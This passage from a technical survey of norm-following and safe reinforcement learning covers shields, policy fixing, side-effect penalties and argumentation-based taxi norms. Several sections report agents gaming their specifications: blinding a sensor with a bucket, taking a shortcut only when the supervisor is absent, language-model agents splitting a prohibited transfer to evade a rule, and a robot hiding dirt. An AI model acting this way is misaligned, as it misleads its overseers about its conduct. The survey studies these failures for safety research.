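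|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 12.5% | 10% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10%, 20% |
| corridor | 12.5% | 20% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% |
| battery | 47.9% | 5% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 4.7%, 84% |
| small drone map | 24.0% | 20% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% |
| large drone map | 91.2% | 20% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% |

The shield with fixed extra risk tended to allow either everything or nothing. In the battery task it allowed everything and exceeded the limit almost tenfold. The lenient shield kept to the limit in every task and usually allowed far more than the classical one. On the large drone map, though, the shield without a guarantee was both safer and more permissive, so requiring a guarantee can worsen results where a method without one happens to work.

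In the second corridor row, the agent was within the limit from the start, yet the lenient shield blocked 6% of its choices because it had to learn which ones to approve. The method processed at least 700 choices per second and needed a modest amount of extra memory, less than 500 MB, but this grows with the number of different histories it encounters.

This method needs more information than a classical shield, because the program needs the probability of every outcome. Other researchers try to learn the model during training. Some infer a small state machine from the agent's experience, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) belongs to the same line of work. A learned model can miss dangers, since a tile may be unsafe even if the agent has never slipped on it. Heck and colleagues point out that their guarantee would carry over to a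 learned model only if the model's accuracy were also guaranteed.

### Why returning is harder than not leaving

Shields are well suited to rules like "Never enter a hole", but they can also enforce rules with time limits. The Seaquest oxygen rule is an achievement obligation with a deadline, and the bomb rule allows a short stay. A shield can enforce both because each is broken at a definite step. The program adds a timer or counter to the state and treats "time up" as a bad state, just like a hole. "Spend no more than two consecutive steps outside the safe area" has the same form.

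A shield has trouble with a norm that applies only after another norm has been violated. Suppose the agent ought never to leave the safe area and, if it does leave, ought to return. If the shield enforces the first norm, the agent never leaves and the second norm never applies. If the agent gets out anyway, through a slide missing from the model, the shield treats the game as won and from then on allows every move, including those that lead farther from safety, so it doesn't enforce the second norm either.

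Switching to probabilities doesn't help. Once the agent has left the safe area, the chance that it leaves at some point in the episode is 100% whatever it does next, so all its moves have the same risk. The designer could add a second shield that enforces only the duty to return when the agent is already outside. This would work for one pair of norms, but a chain of such duties would need a shield for each one.

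Neufeld and colleagues ran into the same obstacle in 2022 when they translated norms into a form that a shield can use. Their algorithm uses a theorem prover to check whether each combination of labels violates a norm, and lists those that do as bad states. The shield must then keep the agent out of every state on the list. For the merchant with the two pacifist norms, any dangerous area is a bad state, whether the merchant hands over its goods there or fights, so the list doesn't distinguish the better response from the worse one.

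The first version of the algorithm also handled norms about actions incorrectly. When a car had to stop at a red light, the algorithm counted the state as bad even if the driver was about to brake, because the labels did not yet include stopping. Under a ban on drinking while driving, it did not count "driving" as a bad state, although a driver could take a drink in that state. The researchers added separate lists of mandatory and prohibited actions to address these errors.

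### Adding a norm to a trained agent

A shield that corrects proposals can be attached to an agent whose training is finished. The agent's learned values, however, still assume that the blocked moves are available. Suppose the agent on the grid with the forbidden strip finished its training before anyone banned the strip. It is on the bottom row, directly in front of the strip and four moves from the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no slipping, its learned values are:

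| Move | Learned value |
|---|---|
| right, into the strip | 0.73 |
| down, against the edge | 0.66 |
| up | 0.59 |
| left | 0.59 |

The shield blocks the move to the right and takes the agent's second choice, which is down. The edge keeps the agent in place, so the same thing happens on every later step. Moving down ranks second because, without the shield, it would delay the agent's direct route by only one move. An agent trained with the shield would not make this mistake, because its values would never have been based on the forbidden route.

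To get round the strip, the agent has to plan several moves ahead. Adam and Eiter proposed *policy fixing* to do this. When a new norm comes into force, a planner based on answer set programming takes over choosing the moves. It looks for a short plan with as few violations as possible and otherwise follows the agent's learned preferences. They intend it as a stopgap until someone retrains the agent. One of their examples is a self-driving car that obeys all the traffic rules but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. Its owner would want to correct this at once, without taking the car off the road for weeks.

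The test case is the *Gardener game*. An agent moves north, east, south or west on a grid with walls and has learned to reach a target as fast as possible. Some cells contain plants and others contain frogs, which hop to a neighbouring cell at every step. The agent kills any plant or frog whose cell it enters. Its training did not discourage this, and the new norm is "do not kill".

Formally, let $p(\Phi, s, t)$ be the penalty for violating norm $\Phi$ in state $s$ at time $t$. A *policy fix* from the present time $t$ is the policy

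$$\pi' = \arg\min_{\pi''}\ \max_{\sigma}\ \sum_{t' > t} p(\Phi, s_{t'}, t'),$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over all the runs that could result from following $\pi''$. The maximum makes this a worst-case measure. If several policies are equally good, the fix is the one closest to the agent's learned preferences. There are three variants:

- A *strict* fix has a worst-case penalty of zero, so no behaviour of the frogs can lead to a violation.
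- A *utility-based* fix maximises the expected reward minus the worst-case penalty. It may accept a violation if avoiding it would cost too much.
- A *k-step* fix looks only at the next $k$ moves. The agent carries out the first move or two, and the planner then starts again.

The k-step limit exists because planning against every possible behaviour of the environment is extremely hard to compute. It can be combined with either of the other two variants. On a grid with only plants, a strict two-step fix may be easy to find. If there are frogs, a strict fix may keep the agent dodging so that it never reaches the target, so Adam and Eiter used utility-based fixes in their experiments. They also penalised plans that repeat a state, which rules out pushing against the edge. On the other grid, a horizon of six moves lets the planner take the agent all the way round the strip (two up, two right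 and two down).

### Checking every move of the frog

An answer set solver normally searches for one solution that satisfies all the rules. If the frog's moves were part of the search, the solver would pick a plan for the agent together with a convenient path for the frog. This would show only that the agent *might* not kill the frog. The norm requires that the agent not kill the frog on any path the frog could take.

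A single frog with four moves per step has up to $4^6 = 4{,}096$ paths over six steps, and two frogs have almost 17 million combinations. Adam and Eiter divide the work between two parts of the program:

1. The first part proposes a sequence of moves for the agent and works out everything that doesn't depend on the frogs, such as which plants the agent would trample.
2. The second part tests the sequence against the frogs' possible paths. A step is "ok" if the agent and the frog are on different cells and all earlier steps were ok. Paths on which a frog would hop into a wall are impossible, so the program passes them automatically.
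3. The solver accepts the sequence only if the last step is ok on every path.

The third step uses an encoding trick called *saturation*, which lets a single counterexample eliminate the plan. If no plan passes, the program can mark individual steps as "bad" and minimise their number.

This check treats an unlikely violation the same as a certain one. If only one sequence of four hops would put a frog under the agent's feet, a frog that hops at random has a $1/256$ chance of ending up there, but the worst-case penalty is the same as for stepping on a frog that cannot move. The utility-based fix therefore combines an expected reward with a pessimistic count of violations, so the agent will take longer detours than the expected number of kills would justify.

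To save time, the planner considers only a window around the agent, with a radius of three or five cells. An agent and a frog moving towards each other get two cells closer with every step, so a frog just outside a window of radius $r$ can meet the agent after a little more than $r/2$ steps. A six-step plan would need a radius of 12 to cover every frog that could reach the agent. With a radius of five, the check is complete for only the first two steps, and the rest of the plan is safe only from frogs that were inside the window when the plan was made.

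### Results in the garden and elsewhere

The largest grids were 100 by 100 cells, and a quarter of the cells were walls. The table gives averages for grids with 250 plants and 250 frogs, when the planner replanned at every step.

| Window radius, horizon | Plants killed | Frogs killed | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| no fixing | 4.00 | 2.80 | 0.05 |
| 3 cells, 1 step | 2.02 | 1.24 | 0.28 |
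| 3 cells, 4 steps | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 3 cells, 6 steps | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 5 cells, 1 step | 1.90 | 1.12 | 0.42 |
| 5 cells, 4 steps | 0.90 | 0.76 | 1.42 |
| 5 cells, 6 steps | 1.02 | 0.66 | 6.53 |

Looking one step ahead halved the number of kills, and looking four steps ahead halved it again. Looking further ahead helped little. With the larger window, going from four steps to six made each decision more than four times slower and left the total number of kills unchanged. The program also took 55 seconds to start in that setting. Carrying out two moves of each plan before planning again roughly halved the time per step and hardly changed the number of kills.

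Grids without frogs are much easier because there is nothing to check against. On grids with 1,000 plants, one step of look-ahead reduced kills from 11.2 to 6.0. Six steps with the larger window reduced them to 2.7, at 0.41 seconds per step.

Adam and Eiter don't report how much reward the agent lost in the garden, so it is unclear how long its detours were or how often it still reached the target. They also don't say how many of the remaining kills were avoidable. Some may not have been, since a row of plants could block the way to a target on a grid that crowded.

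The paper does report scores for Pac-Man. The table shows those for the ban on eating ghosts in a large maze with four ghosts, based on 1,000 games per setting.

| Setting | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no fixing | 2.28 | 81% | 2,581 |
| 3 cells, 1 step | 0.07 | 76% | 2,014 |
| 5 cells, 1 step | 0.09 | 78% | 2,023 |
| 5 cells, 4 steps | 0.05 | 85% | 2,156 |
| 5 cells, 6 steps | 0.03 | 88% | 2,212 |

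Adam and Eiter note that policy fixing with a horizon of one step amounts to the normative supervisor. One step was enough to prevent nearly all violations here, and planning further ahead mainly helped Pac-Man survive. With the longest plans, Pac-Man won more games than the original agent, which lost some games while hunting ghosts. The planner averaged at most 54 milliseconds per move, which is fast enough for a game.

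The third test used a network router instead of a grid. The router had room for 18 data packages and had to decide which ones to keep. Under the new norms, it should not keep news for more than 10 time steps or delete government data less than 20 steps old. Across five scenarios, violations of the first norm fell from 5,290 to 370 and violations of the second from 287 to 88. All 88 occurred in a single scenario with more government data than the router could hold, so some violations were unavoidable. The number of requests the router could answer from its own store rose in two scenarios, stayed the same in two and fell from 10 to 7 in the remaining one.

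### From fixing a policy to training one

A policy fix changes what the agent does but not what it has learned, so the planner has to correct the same mistake every time it comes up, which adds computing time at each step. According to Neufeld and colleagues, *OFTEN-DEEPRL* ("On-the-Fly Teaching of Ethical Norms to Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents", Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) extends policy fixes to agents with neural networks and also integrates the fixes directly into the network's policy.

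This could remove the delay, since a trained network chooses a move almost instantly. But the network only approximates the plans it learned from. If it acts without the planner, nobody has checked its next move against every path the frog might take, and the designer must again rely on counting violations in test runs.

### Models, horizons and maintenance norms

Neufeld and colleagues point out that both policy fixing and OFTEN-DeepRL need an abstract model of the environment and cover only maintenance obligations. The model for a policy fix has to be complete, but it is less demanding than the one for a probabilistic shield because it lists the possible outcomes without their probabilities. Policy fixing did badly on the frozen lake, where Schmitt's planner ignored slipping and the traverser's movements.

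The short horizon matters most for deadlines. Suppose the agent must return to the safe area by step 20 and the planner looks six steps ahead. Until step 14, no plan it considers contains a violation, so the deadline doesn't affect which plan it chooses. If the agent is ten moves away by then, it can't get back in time. A shield avoids this problem because the winning region accounts for all future steps, but adding the timer to the state multiplies the number of states by about 20.

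However, policy fixing copes better than a shield when the agent has already broken a norm. The sum in the definition begins after the present moment, so it excludes past violations, and the planner compares only what can still happen. If each step outside the safe area carries a penalty, the planner will send an agent outside it back as quickly as possible, provided that the safe area is within its horizon, so the agent needs no separate duty to return.

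But if every such step carries the same penalty, staying outside can't count as worse than leaving, whereas under Schmitt's priority levels it does. To make staying outside worse, the designer would have to add the previous tile to the state.

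## Hazards and side effects that the written norms leave out

In the Gardener game, Adam and Eiter's trained agent killed plants and frogs, but none of these deaths counted as a violation until the researchers added the norm "do not kill". On some of the largest grids, adding the norm raised the agent's violation count from zero to nearly seven per run, although its behaviour had not changed.

A violation count of zero means that the recorded labels and actions never met a listed violation condition in the tested episodes. More episodes give stronger evidence that such violations are rare. If 10,000 independent episodes contain none, the true share of episodes with a violation is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. But the count puts no limit on harms that the list doesn't describe, however many episodes are tested.

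### Visible reward and hidden performance

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, introduces a set of small grid environments that make omissions from the written norms measurable. Each environment has two scoring functions. The agent learns from the *reward function* but never receives the *performance function*, which captures what the designers actually want, including safety. An environment poses a *robustness problem* if the two functions are identical and a *specification problem* if they differ.

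In the island navigation environment, a robot has to cross an island to reach a goal. The robot isn't waterproof, so entering the water breaks it and ends the episode. At every step it receives its distance from the nearest water, and it should keep this distance above zero, even while learning. This requirement is in effect a written norm with a simple violation condition.

In the irreversible side-effect environment, a box stands between the agent and the goal. The agent can push the box but not pull it. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can later push it back. The reward is 50 for reaching the goal, minus 1 per move. The hidden performance function also subtracts 10 for a box in a corner, or 5 for a box against a continuous wall. If the short route takes five moves and the longer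 one seven, the scores are:

| Route | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| short, box ends in the corner | 45 | 35 |
| longer, box can be moved back | 43 | 43 |

Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each environment. Both learned to reach the goal on the island, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times in the process. Neither algorithm had a way to use the distance signal, so they ignored it. In the box environment, both earned a high reward but ignored whether the box could be moved back. These results exclude the worst quarter of the training runs.

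Counting violations would have revealed only the first failure. The agent violated the norm "keep out of the water" over 100 times during training, but the box environment has no norm about the box, so the count there is zero.

The island is a robustness problem, and the box is a specification problem. Leike and colleagues argue that robustness problems tend to correct themselves, because an agent that copes better with its environment also earns more reward. A faulty reward function gives the agent no reason to correct it, which suggests that specification problems deserve more attention. This argument doesn't fully cover the island, because a trained agent earns more by avoiding the water but loses no reward even if it broke a hundred robots while learning. The researchers had to count steps into the water separately, since neither scoring function adds them up over training.

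Leike and colleagues defend grading an agent on a score it never receives, which one could call unfair. They argue that designers of real systems are likely to face the same situation, and that an agent could still do well if it had general habits, such as preferring reversible actions. Training agents on the hidden scoring function would defeat the purpose, because each function applies only to its own grid.

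### Inverse Reward Design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hazard missing from both the training environment and the reward function. In its example, an engineer called Alice designs a robot for terrain with dirt paths and grass. Her reward function favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. After deployment, the robot comes across lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the function literally drives straight through.

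The literal robot treats lava as weakly permitted, in the deontic sense that no norm forbids it. But Alice had no reason to write a ban, so its absence is not evidence of what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat her reward function as evidence of what she wants and interpret it in light of the environment she had in mind.

Let $\phi(\xi)$ list the features of a route $\xi$, such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain. A reward function is a list of weights $w$, and the route earns $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. Alice wrote the weights $\tilde w$ for the training environment $\tilde M$, while $w^*$ are the weights that match what she really wants. The method assumes that she was more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in training, judged by $w^*$:

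$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big).$$

The average is over the routes the robot would take in training under Alice's weights, and $\beta$ represents how reliable she is as a designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for $w^*$.

Every training route has zero steps on lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero. Candidate reward functions that give −10, 0 or +10 per lava tile therefore explain Alice's choice equally well, and the robot learns nothing about which is right. It does become fairly sure about grass, because a designer who liked grass would be unlikely to write a function that avoids it.

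This uncertainty is useless if the robot only averages over it. Suppose the strip on the earlier grid is lava that nobody mentioned, each move reduces the reward by 1, and the three lava weights are equally likely. The direct route takes six moves, one of them onto lava, and the detour takes ten.

| Lava weight | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −16 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +10 | 4 | −10 |
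| average | −6 | −10 |
| worst case | −16 | −10 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the direct route, exactly as the literal robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot therefore plans for the worst case. It draws a sample of plausible weights and chooses the route

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\sum_{s_t \in \xi}\ \min_{w}\ w^\top\phi(s_t).$$

In preliminary tests, taking the minimum at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route, probably because the robot then avoids lava if even one sampled candidate penalises it.

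The main test measured how often the robot touched lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps contained 5% lava. When the robot could recognise each kind of terrain, the new method avoided lava reliably, unlike literal planning. The method still helped in a harder version, where the robot had no lava detector and instead received 50 numbers per tile, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every tile into dirt, grass or target, because it could then label a lava tile as a target.

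A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The candidate reward functions must also include one close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the candidates need not come from the set of functions the designer could have written, so a designer's crude vocabulary doesn't have to limit the robot.

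A more serious limit is that the method assumes the designer's reward works well in training. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) notes that the method therefore can't prevent side effects caused by a reward that is already wrong in training. In the box environment, the box is present from the start, so the method would treat the designer's failure to penalise the corner as evidence that the corner is acceptable.

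Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* goes further and treats the whole cost function as unknown, to be learned from people's preferences.

### Penalising side effects without a list

Krakovna and colleagues try to avoid listing harms altogether. They penalise the agent for changing its surroundings in general, by subtracting a penalty from the ordinary reward:

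$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'$ is a *baseline* state of the world, and $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it. The weight $\beta$ must be large enough that an agent crossing a room walks round a vase, but small enough that an agent told to make an omelette still breaks the eggs.

A simple measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. The trouble is that an agent that has broken one vase already incurs the maximum penalty, so it has no reason to spare the others. *Relative reachability* instead measures how many states the agent has put out of reach:

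$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

In the simplest version, $R(s;x)$ is 1 if the agent can reach state $x$ from $s$, and 0 otherwise. If we ignore the agent's position, two vases give four possible states, since each vase is either broken or intact. Breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking both makes three unreachable, so the penalty is 3/4.

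The choice of measure decided the result in the box environment. Even the careful route makes the exact baseline unreachable, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box after pushing it back. The simple measure therefore penalises both routes equally. Relative reachability penalises the corner route more, because pushing the box into the corner rules out every state with the box elsewhere. On a scale from 0 for the corner route to 1 for the careful route, agents scored 0 with either no penalty or the simple measure, and close to 1 with relative reachability.

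These are averages over 20 runs, but Krakovna and colleagues chose $\beta$ by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden performance. A designer who doesn't know which harms to look for can't tune the penalty that way.

*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's *Conservative Agency* (2019), uses goals instead of states. The agent learns how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, and its penalty for action $a$ is based on

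$$\sum_i \big|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\big|,$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The idea is that serious damage affects many goals at once. Spilt paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor. The auxiliary functions can therefore be random, and none has to resemble the goal the designer forgot to state. On a crate grid modelled on the box environment, an ordinary Q-learning agent pushed the crate into the corner, while the penalised agent did not. Five random functions were enough.

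Both experiments used tiny grids. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells come to life or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent has to build or remove patterns, or just find the exit, and can easily destroy fragile green patterns along the way without affecting its reward. Some levels also contain yellow patterns that grow at random. As a first attempt at safety, Wainwright and Eckersley penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives averages over 100 levels per task, with damage as a share of the possible maximum.

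| Task | Penalty per cell | Task completed | Green damage | Yellow damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| remove patterns amid random growth | 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| remove patterns amid random growth | 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| find the exit | 0 | 64% | 0.62 | – |
| find the exit | 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.65 | – |

In the removal task, the penalty increased damage to the yellow patterns tenfold, because it also counted random growth as a change and the agent destroyed that growth to restore the starting state. In the exit task, even a mild penalty mostly kept the agent from finding the exit, and it did not reduce damage to the green patterns.

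Attainable utility preservation did better in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), which used a single auxiliary function learned from random exploration. On a building task with random growth, the agent earned 111% of the unpenalised agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. On an easier removal task, side effects fell by only a quarter, and on a building task with more green cells, the agent earned less reward than it did without the penalty. The agent stopped moving when the penalty was large enough.

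Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a search over penalty sizes on SafeLife. In the building task, every agent had a lower combined score than one that does nothing. The score gives side effects a weight of 200 and reward only 75, so a different weighting could change this result. No intermediate penalty worked well in the removal task either, because as the penalty grew, the agent gave up the task before it became safer.

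### The choice of baseline and measure

A designer who uses a general penalty no longer has to list every harm, but still has to specify a baseline and a measure. Each baseline that Krakovna and colleagues examined can lead to bad behaviour:

| Baseline | Example of what goes wrong |
|---|---|
| the state at the start | The agent takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt because a customer would otherwise eat it, which is an irreversible change. |
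| the state if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to be smashed, as would have happened without it. |
| the state if the agent had skipped its last action | On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. |

Wainwright and Eckersley add that under the last baseline, a self-driving car might treat letting go of the wheel as its least disruptive option. Following the road would be a better default, but someone would have to write that rule specifically for driving.

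More recent work still depends on the choice of a reference action. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is the rate at which an action causes harm compared with the reference action, which the designer either names or takes from an existing policy. If the reference action is itself harmful, an equally harmful action looks safe.

The measure also contains judgements about what matters. Under relative reachability, the penalty is 1/2 for breaking the first vase, 1/4 for the second and 1/8 for the third, so the tenth adds less than a thousandth, whereas a violation count treats every vase alike. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps based on human feedback, but this again requires someone to specify what is valuable.

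In Schmitt's frozen lake, relative reachability without discounting would penalise the agent for collecting a present, even when `missedPresents` is in force, because the agent can't put the present back. It would not penalise ten steps along the edge of a hole if the agent didn't fall in, because those steps leave the lake unchanged. A general penalty can catch lasting damage that the written norms omit, but norms about taking risks are still needed.

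### Five gaps in a norm list

The examples so far involve different kinds of omission, which need different repairs. The table gives an example of each on a grid of tiles.

| Gap | Example | Violation count |
|---|---|---|
| unlisted hazard | The norms cover holes but not cracked ice, and the agent shares a cracked tile with the traverser. | 0 |
| wrong label | A tile beside a hole lacks the label "unsafe", and the agent walks on it. | 0 |
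| missing exception | The way round the strip is closed and the agent crosses it to reach an injured person, as anyone would want. | 1 |
| missing duty after a violation | The norms forbid leaving the safe area but don't require a return, and the agent stays out for 50 steps. | 1 |
| count the agent can lower | One tile has a switch that turns off the label sensor, and the agent presses it before crossing the strip. | 0 |

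An unlisted hazard and a wrong label can produce the same log, but only the unlisted hazard requires a new norm. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between hazards missing from the cost function and hazards whose cost the agent's model underestimates.

When an agent trains with a cost limit, it matters whether a hazard is missing from its learned cost model or from the written norms. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) describes a case with two actions and a cost limit of zero. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. The unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a true cost of 1, but the cost model was trained without any examples of the unsafe event and predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The agent therefore picks the unsafe action. The real violations raise the Lagrangian multiplier, but the agent's choice doesn't change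 because the multiplier is applied to a predicted cost of zero. The designer can at least see the multiplier rising, which wouldn't happen if the norms omitted the hazard, because the violations wouldn't be counted.

Of the five gaps, only a missing exception makes the agent look worse than it is. It does harm when someone enforces the norm, because a shield would keep the agent from reaching the injured person.

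The last gap has the most experimental evidence. One of Leike and colleagues' environments rewards the agent for every tomato plant that looks watered, and the agent can put a bucket over its head that makes all of them look watered. In another, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut across a certain tile, but only when a supervisor is present. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to use the bucket, and to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents split a prohibited transfer into several permitted ones without being told to evade the rule.

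An agent can also keep its count low by doing nothing, as the merchant did near its home. In *RLVP*, agents trained with a penalty but no reward for the outcome did not complete the task in any run.

*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a safety specification state what it protects, which situations count as hazards, when the condition must hold and what authority the agent has. Stating these can expose some of the hazards that the norms omit. For example, "Stay off tiles next to holes" identifies a hazard but not what the norm protects. If it protects the agent, the norms should cover cracked ice too. The survey also recommends checking safety both throughout the episode and at its end, because an agent can complete its task and still leave a person or an object in danger.

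An agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a faulty reward, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out. In Leike and colleagues' boat race, for example, agents earned points by going back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps, which breaks no safety norm.

### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) presents a small environment for measuring how well norms against known tricks work. A robot on a five-by-five grid has 40 steps to deal with four units of dirt. It can vacuum up one unit at a time and carry it to a bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A simple sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty. It never counts the bin's cell, so its reading starts at 20 and can reach at most 24. The true objective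 is the number of units delivered to the bin, which the robot never observes.

Osei trained one robot on the sensor reading alone and another on the reading plus two prohibitions, against covering dirt and against still carrying dirt at the end of the episode. Each violation carried a penalty of 2. Covering a unit of dirt raises the sensor reading by only 1, so the penalty outweighs the gain.

| Result of the final run | Sensor only | With the two norms |
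|---|---|---|
| sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| units delivered | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| units covered | 2 | 0 |

The sensor can't distinguish the two robots, although the second cleaned up half the dirt and the first none. The penalties don't fully explain this difference, because half of each training batch for the second robot came from recorded examples of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these examples, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards those of the first. *RLVP* also recommends a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour, together with a reward for fulfilling a norm.

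Osei proves that in this environment,

$$\text{rise in sensor reading} = \text{units delivered} + \text{violations}.$$

For the second robot, this gives $3 = 2 + 1$. The remaining violation means the robot was still carrying a unit of dirt when time ran out, although the paper describes its behaviour as free of both tricks. For the first robot, the paper lists a rise of 2 and two violations, but a rise of 2 from 20 gives a reading of 22, not 23. A third unit, picked up but never delivered, would explain the difference.

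The equation implies that if a program caps the violations at $K$, the robot must deliver at least the rise in the sensor reading minus $K$. With no violations, every cell that newly reads as clean really is clean. But a robot that never moves also has no violations, and it leaves all four units of dirt on the floor.

The proof works because the robot must have covered, delivered or kept each unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor. Osei warns that the equation may not hold in other environments. If the robot could also sweep dirt through a doorway, the sensor reading would rise without a delivery or a violation.

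## Taxi and NormGym: disputed norms and unwritten norms

In Osei's cleaning grid, as in the earlier examples, one author wrote the norms and decided what they covered. But people who agree on a norm may still disagree about its exceptions, and many of the norms people follow are unwritten. Researchers have tried letting several parties argue over when a norm applies, and letting the agent infer norms from others' behaviour.

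### Arguments that switch a norm off

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), Alcaraz trains a simulated taxi under three norms that prohibit driving on pavement tiles, speeding, and stopping on the road. Two stakeholders, the taxi company and the police, supply arguments about when these norms apply.

Constitutive norms, which define what counts as what, turn facts about the grid into arguments. The term "late" needs such a norm, unlike "pavement", which is a type of tile. The taxi company counts carrying a passenger in the evening as being late, and it counts morning and night as out of service. The police count a parking spot less than four units away as nearby.

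The arguments, including the norm itself, form a graph in which some attack others. To decide whether the norm stands, a program accepts every argument that has no attackers and rejects whatever those arguments attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, rejects whatever that argument attacks, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The accepted arguments are called the *grounded extension*.

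The argument "this is a taxi" attacks the ban on stopping on the road, and "out of service" and "parking nearby" both attack that argument.

| Situation | What happens in the graph | May the taxi stop on the road? |
|---|---|---|
| in service, no parking nearby | "this is a taxi" defeats the norm | yes |
| in service, parking nearby | "parking nearby" defeats "this is a taxi", so the norm stands | no |
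| morning or night | "out of service" defeats "this is a taxi", so the norm stands | no |

While a norm is defeated, the taxi can do what the norm forbids without committing a violation. Being late defeats the speeding ban, unless the police's argument that cities allow no exceptions applies. No argument attacks the pavement ban, so it is never defeated.

If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders decides between them. If the ranking doesn't settle the dispute, the program treats the norm as defeated, which favours the taxi. A designer would probably want the opposite default for a serious safety norm.

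The arguments are needed only for training. The company can leave them out of the deployed taxi, which keeps each stakeholder's reasoning private, and reconnect them after an accident to work out which norms applied.

### Results on the Taxi grids

This program sends the taxi a separate signal of −1 for every violation, whereas the normative supervisor in Pac-Man blocks moves. The taxi chooses the move with the fewest expected violations and uses expected reward only to break ties.

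The grid measures 10 by 10 tiles. The taxi earns 100 points for delivering a customer and loses 1 point for each slow move and 0.5 for each fast one. It can pick up the customer on the road or at a parking spot, but it loses 5 points for using a parking spot because the customer has to walk there. Alcaraz trained the taxi for two million steps on the first two versions of the task.

| Version | What is different | Result |
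|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | – | 77 points out of a possible 79 |
| Taxi-B | waiting without a customer is free, and a pickup earns 50 points (45 at the parking spot) | 140.5 points, the maximum |
| Taxi-C | with 10% probability, the speeding ban stays in force despite an exception | the taxi obeyed the ban when it applied |
| Taxi-D | there is a shortcut across a pavement tile | a strict taxi did not use it, a tolerant one did |

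In Taxi-A, the taxi lost two points because the clock in its state changes only every five steps. It couldn't detect exactly when the morning ended and its service began, so it moved back one step instead of picking up the customer.

Taxi-C tests whether a human operator can override the arguments. The operator's setting is part of the taxi's state, so the taxi can learn to behave differently when the exception is switched off. Alcaraz points out that the override also gives an attacker a way to switch norms off, and suggests making the most sensitive norms impossible to override.

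The tolerant taxi in Taxi-D accepts any move with at most one more expected violation than the best move. This gives it more reward in exchange for one violation. However, like a shield that allows a fixed extra risk per move, the rule doesn't limit the total number of violations over a long trip.

Alcaraz judged the final behaviour by watching a run of each trained agent, so it is unclear how often training would succeed. The merchant's single paths have the same limitation.

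### Waiting for the exception

In Taxi-B, the taxi committed no violations but behaved in a way nobody intended. Waiting carried no penalty, so the taxi delayed the pickup until evening, when having a customer on board made it "late" and defeated the speeding ban. The score of 140.5 fits a parking-spot pickup followed by nine fast moves ($45 + 100 - 9 \times 0.5$). At normal speed, the same trip would have earned 136.

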